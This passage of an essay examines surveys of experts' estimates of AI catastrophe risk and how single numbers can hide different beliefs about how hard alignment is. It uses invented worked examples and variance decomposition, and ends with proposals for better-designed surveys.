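- people who study the social and political side of safety, or the risks from many AI systems interacting
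- people around the AI company Anthropic

An attendee thought that about two and a half of these five were "decently" represented. The second commenter cared more about whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the majority view from each group, and expected their record on this to be middling. He also doubted that everyone at such a large meeting was really a leader.

The list shows that well-informed people believe the field has camps. But several of its labels describe employers, movements or professions. The commenter said he wasn't claiming that the people around Anthropic had a coherent worldview, and without shared reasons they would not be a camp in the sense used here. In the 2021 survey, respondents who named MIRI gave clearly higher answers than those at other organisations, which gives some support to one label. Insiders can also misjudge the field, as AE Studio's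 respondents may have done when they guessed what their own community believed.

The objection makes the median of 25% a poor guide to the whole safety field, but the range of answers becomes more interesting. If the guests did come mostly from one social circle, then people who share an office, a reading list and friends can still give estimates anywhere from 5% to 95%.

### The 2026 expert panel

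In 2022, argument failed to close the gap between experts and superforecasters. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, offers some evidence on whether events would close it, because it surveys both groups repeatedly. Of the 277 experts who took part in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, and the others were economists, people in industry and researchers at policy think tanks.

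The two groups have moved closer on how much AI will change society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the previous summer. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is the technology of a decade, 8 the technology of a century and 9 the technology of a millennium. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap shrank by about half because the superforecasters' average rose more.

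This fits what the sceptics said in 2023, that they would respond more to real developments than to theory. However, the scale measures the size of AI's impact, and a technology can transform society without endangering it. Most individuals also changed their forecasts little, with 74% staying within one point.

A few weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reported panelists' estimates of the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70%, higher than the experts' 62% and the general public's 35%.

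Panelists also estimated the chance of the much larger catastrophe from the 2022 tournament, in which more than 10% of people die within five years. They did so for two scenarios, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The institute's summary gives these medians for the experts.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
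|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same median expert forecast, extended to 2100, is five times as high if progress is rapid. Two experts who disagree only about the speed of AI progress could therefore give 2% and 10%, a gap about as large as the one between superforecasters and AI experts in 2022.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about how fast progress would be, and also about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act. The question about smaller disasters was also one of the main differences between the sceptical and concerned groups in 2023. The answer depends at least as much on how people will respond to danger as on how hard alignment is.

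Experts and superforecasters may still disagree about extinction, even though they now agree about smaller disasters. In the 2022 tournament, they often agreed about near-term developments but disagreed about whether humanity would survive the century.

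## What individual answers can show about a camp's view of difficulty

None of the main surveys asked researchers how likely alignment is to be easy or hard, so readers have to infer this from estimates of the chance of catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does something like this for several well-known experts. It splits the chance of catastrophe into four component probabilities and picks values that roughly reproduce each expert's published estimate. For example, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has given 70%, and the paper gets 73% by setting one component at 0.95 and the other three at 0.8. Many other sets of values would fit his estimate just as well, and the paper offers its own only as rough guesses.

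### One number, many beliefs

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how difficult alignment could be. In the optimistic scenario, the techniques of 2023 are already largely sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and the problem is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic didn't say how likely it thought each scenario was.

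Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 2% if alignment is easy, 30% if it is intermediate and 90% if it is hard. These figures are invented, and so are the people and camps in the examples below. The 2% covers dangers that remain even when AI does what its owners want. The 90% allows for the possibility that people decide not to build AI that is hard to align.

A consistent person's overall estimate is the sum of the three risks, each multiplied by how likely she thinks that world is.

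| | Easy | Intermediate | Hard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.4 + 24 + 0 = 24.4% |
| Ben | 75% | 0% | 25% | 1.5 + 0 + 22.5 = 24% |

Ana and Ben give the same survey answers but hold different views of difficulty. Ana is sure that alignment is solvable and fairly sure that it will take a lot of work, while Ben thinks it is probably easy, but hopeless if it isn't.

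Ana and Ben should therefore disagree about what to do. Anthropic expects safety research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios and to make little difference in the pessimistic ones. If a large research programme would cut the risk in the intermediate world from 30% to 10% and change nothing in the other two, Ana's estimate would fall to 8.4% and Ben's would stay at 24%. Ben has more reason to fund tests that show which world he is in, or to support a treaty that would stop development in the hard one. They should also react differently to new evidence, since proof that the hard world is impossible would lower Ben's estimate to 2% but wouldn't change Ana's.

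*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists risk estimates of 46% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and 50% for Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. It also warns that such estimates are very sensitive to assumptions about alignment difficulty and how institutions will respond. The similarity of the two numbers is therefore weak evidence that the two men see the technical problem in the same way.

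A single answer does rule out some beliefs. Anyone who accepts the three invented risks and answers 24% can assign the hard world a probability of at most 25%, and must assign the easy world between 21% and 75%. Lower answers are more restrictive. An answer of 5%, the usual median among machine-learning authors, would require assigning the easy world at least 89%.

This calculation only works if everyone agrees on the risk in each world, so it doesn't show that the median author is confident that alignment is easy. Carla, who is certain that alignment is hard, would also answer 5% if she expected governments to ban the dangerous systems and therefore put the risk in the hard world at 5%.

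Researchers disagree about the risk at a given level of difficulty. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of alignment difficulty that runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem in computer science, to impossible. Evan Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that if alignment is only as hard as the steam engine, developers could still fail, but he doesn't expect them to. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* quotes this but argues that "we likely still die" unless governments and developers take the risk more seriously. Two people who were both certain that alignment is at the steam-engine level could therefore give risk estimates on opposite sides of 50%.

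Hubinger also describes roughly, without numbers, how likely he finds different levels of difficulty. He thinks it is still very possible that alignment is a problem on the scale of the Apollo program, and he is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP. His reason is that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem, since people can still check directly what current models do. Readers learn more about his view of difficulty from this description than they would from a probability of catastrophe.

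Respondents also may not do the multiplication at all. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, studied American economists who had given both a single prediction and a full set of probabilities for growth and inflation. Most of the single predictions matched the middle of the forecaster's own distribution, by one measure or another. Many didn't, and those tended to be too optimistic, often from the same forecasters in survey after survey. Engelberg and colleagues point out that people's predictions can therefore differ when their beliefs are the same, or match when their beliefs differ.

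Something similar could happen with AI, although a forecast of inflation differs in kind from a probability of catastrophe. If Ben thinks only about the world he considers most likely, he will write 2%, while Ana will write 30%. Nobody seems to have checked how often AI researchers answer this way.

### Averages that describe nobody

Now take two camps of equal size, whose members all agree with one another.

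| | Easy | Intermediate | Hard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 70% | 25% | 5% | 13.4% |
| Camp B | 5% | 25% | 70% | 70.6% |
| Equal mixture | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 42% |

In this example, everyone in camp A thinks alignment is probably easy, and everyone in camp B thinks it is probably hard. Nobody is torn between the two, though the bottom row makes the field look undecided. If every researcher were torn, the mean would be the same 42%, but they would be much keener on research to find out whether alignment is easy or hard.

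The median is no better here. It is 13.4% with 51 people from camp A and 49 from camp B, but it jumps to 70.6% if two people move from camp A to camp B.

This problem also arises in other fields. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of decisions about restoring rivers, notes that large differences between experts may reflect different schools of thought. It suggests that it may be best to keep such judgments separate and work out what follows from each.

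#### The part of the spread that a survey can see

A result in probability theory called the *law of total variance* shows how much a survey of point estimates leaves out. Variance is a measure of spread: the average squared distance from the mean. The law divides the spread of the pooled beliefs into two parts:

total spread = average spread within people + spread between people's means

The "within people" variance measures how unsure each person is about which of the three worlds is real. For a member of camp A, whose mean is 13.4%, it is 0.70 × (2 − 13.4)² + 0.25 × (30 − 13.4)² + 0.05 × (90 − 13.4)², or about 453. For a member of camp B it is about 911, so the average is 682. Each camp's mean is 28.6 points from the overall mean of 42%, so the variance between people is 28.6², or about 818.

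| | Camps A and B | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average spread within people | 682 | 789 |
| Spread between people | 818 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1,500 | 789 |

A survey that collects one number from each person shows only the middle row. That row is a little over half of the total for the two camps. For Ana and Ben it is almost nothing, so an organiser who saw their answers would report almost perfect agreement.

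Someone who gives a 24% chance of catastrophe is unsure whether it will happen, and Ana and Ben are about equally unsure of that. They differ in how unsure they are about how hard the problem is. Ana thinks the risk could be 2% or 30%, depending on the difficulty, while Ben thinks it could be 2% or 90%.

Economists can measure both the spread within each forecaster's answer and the spread between forecasters because some of their surveys ask for full probability distributions. Vansteenberghe's *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) separates the two in inflation forecasts that the European Central Bank has collected since 1999, from around 60 respondents each quarter. The spread within individual forecasters makes up 73% of the total, and a survey that asked only for single predictions would have missed it. The proportion for AI risk could be quite different.

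People can agree more even as they become less sure. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models forecasters whose information gets older. As they know less about the present, their predictions move back towards the same long-run average, and so closer together. Some of the many 5% answers from machine-learning authors may similarly be a shared default among people who have thought little about the question.

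The full division still misses that Ana and Ben differ in *which* worlds they believe in, because it only compares people's means and adds up their doubts. An average hides this difference too. In Vansteenberghe's example from inflation, two forecasters can each report a distribution with its longer tail on the high side, and the average of the two distributions can still have its longer tail on the low side. He therefore calculates every statistic for each person first and averages only the results.

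### Gaps that wording or invitations can create

In practice, researchers don't all answer the same question, and some don't reply, though the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. Either problem can produce a gap between two groups that has nothing to do with alignment.

A survey's wording can change the gap between the camps' answers. Suppose a second survey also counts a permanent dictatorship that people set up with obedient AI, and that this raises the risk in the easy world from 2% to 20%, with no change in the other two. Camp A's answer almost doubles, from 13.4% to 26%. Camp B's rises only from 70.6% to 71.5%, because its members give the easy world so little weight. The ratio of camp B's answer to camp A's falls from more than five to less than three, although nobody has changed their mind about difficulty. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* makes the underlying point that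 misuse is a relatively bigger problem the easier alignment is, so including misuse in the question affects the answers of optimists about alignment most.

Who is invited can change the mean answer just as much. If four-fifths of one organiser's contacts are in camp A and the rest are in camp B, the mean will be 0.8 × 13.4 + 0.2 × 70.6, or about 25%. If another organiser's contacts are four-fifths camp B, it will be about 59%, even though both have surveyed the same field. A group made up entirely of Anas, or entirely of Bens, would also give a mean very close to 25%.

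Both effects are plausible in the real surveys, which differed in their wording and their guest lists.

### Why a large gap still means something

The surveys do provide some evidence about differences between groups. Machine-learning authors gave a median of 5% in 2023, and the safety leaders who answered in February 2026 gave a median of 25%. In AI Impacts' own experiment, changing the wording at most doubled the median, so wording alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap.

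The three-world example gives some idea of what such a gap implies. If both groups accept the invented risks, a person at 5% has to give the easy world a probability of at least 89%, and a person at 25% can give it at most 74%. These ranges don't overlap, so the two typical members must disagree about the difficulty of alignment. They could hold identical views of difficulty only if they disagreed about the risks, which would not be a disagreement about alignment. The person at 25% would then have to think the average danger across the three worlds was five times as high.

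The reasons respondents give for their estimates help to show how much of their concern is about alignment. In the 2023 project that paired sceptics with concerned participants, the concerned group attributed most of their worry to the lack of an accepted solution to alignment, and their probabilities of catastrophe alone could not have shown this.

People who worry about AI are more likely to join a safety organisation. This selection effect undermines the claim that studying the problem made the staff worried, but not the claim that they are worried. The surveys are good evidence that safety researchers as a group see more danger than machine-learning authors do. They are weaker evidence that the two groups disagree about how hard alignment is, and very weak evidence about the size of that disagreement.

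### Questions for a better survey

*How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) calls difficulty a major crux that explains much of the variation in experts' estimates. That is plausible, but the existing data aren't enough to test it, because nobody has asked the same people all four of the necessary questions.

| Question | Who it would tell apart |
|---|---|
| How do you divide 100% among these levels of difficulty? | Ana and Ben |
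| At each level, what is the chance of an existential catastrophe? | Someone who expects alignment to be hard and someone who expects developers to be careless |
| At each level, what would the chance be with a stated amount of extra work? | Someone who thinks research would help and someone who doesn't |
| Which of these groups, if any, do you belong to, and why? | A camp and a set of people with similar numbers |

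With three levels, this comes to nine numbers and a short written answer.

Olah's levels need careful definitions because their labels could refer to the amount of work or to the kind of insight required. *How hard a problem is alignment?* gives rough estimates, made with the help of language models, of the work behind each. Making steam engines safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and the rocketry that led to Apollo took about 3.5 million. Mathematicians have so far put only 3,000 to 6,000 into P versus NP, less than steam engine safety took, although Olah's scale ranks P versus NP as harder.

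*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* offers a better starting point because it defines each level by the technique that would be enough. At level 2, training on human feedback works. At level 6, developers also need tools that inspect a model's internal workings, and at level 8 they need a theory of how models generalise before they build dangerous models. At level 10, alignment is impossible. A short questionnaire could group the levels into three bands, divided at the scale's two existing breaks. Above level 3, good behaviour under testing no longer shows that a system is safe, and above level 7, systems suddenly become so capable that earlier techniques fail.

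The survey would also have to say how capable the AI is. Some researchers want a method that works for systems of any intelligence, and others would settle for one that can align an AI capable enough to take over alignment research. These groups could answer differently while agreeing about every technical fact. A commenter on CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* wrote that his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions. An organiser accepted the point but worried that more detailed questions would put people off.

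Survey questions also need to define "extra work". In Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, one respondent reasoned that a civilisation willing to stop everything for 200 years of research would also accept slower or less capable AI, and that this patience alone would remove most of the risk. A question could separate the effect of research from the effect of patience by specifying, say, twice as many alignment researchers over ten years, with the same competition between developers.

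As a check, organisers could first ask for the overall chance of catastrophe and then compare it with the figure that the other answers imply. If Ben had written 2% at the start, the gap between that and 24% would show that he had been thinking only of the most likely world. Organisers should also let people say that they have no view. Otherwise, someone with no view might give each of the three worlds a probability of one third and come out at about 41%, which would look like serious alarm.

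The question about camps should come last, so that a label doesn't influence the other answers. Bensinger (2023), in *AI Views Snapshots*, complained that online discussions of AI risk tend to be about which tribe a person belongs to. In response, he made a chart on which people mark probabilities for separate statements, including whether researchers will solve enough of the alignment problem in time. The chart is fairly similar to the survey described here, but volunteers filled it in for themselves, and it has no question about the risk at each level of difficulty.

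If a survey records both the camp and the beliefs of each respondent, the law of total variance can show how much of the variation in belief lies between camps. Suppose two camps are the same size, and members of camp A give the hard world a probability of 5% on average while members of camp B give it 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points inside each camp. The variance between camps is then 32.5², or about 1,056, and the variance within them is 10², or 100. Camp labels therefore account for 91% of the variance in belief about the hard world. If they accounted for only 5%, the camps would be little more than social circles, with members' beliefs about the hard world varying almost entirely within each camp.

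None of this would make the answers accurate. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking experts about things they might observe directly, such as how many patients recover. Nobody has observed the alignment of an AI far more capable than people, and respondents may have no stable belief about it before they take the survey.

Repeating the survey would help to show whether they do. Boero, Smith and Wallis found that forecasters in a Bank of England survey differed a good deal in how uncertain they were, and that the same people tended to remain more uncertain than the others. The American and European surveys of professional forecasters also publish their data, including the full distributions (Clements, Rich and Tracy, *Surveys of Professionals*, 2022). A similar panel of AI researchers could record what each member believed before an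 important result and how much that belief changed afterwards. If strong evidence against the hard world appeared, Ben's estimate should drop sharply and Ana's should hardly change.
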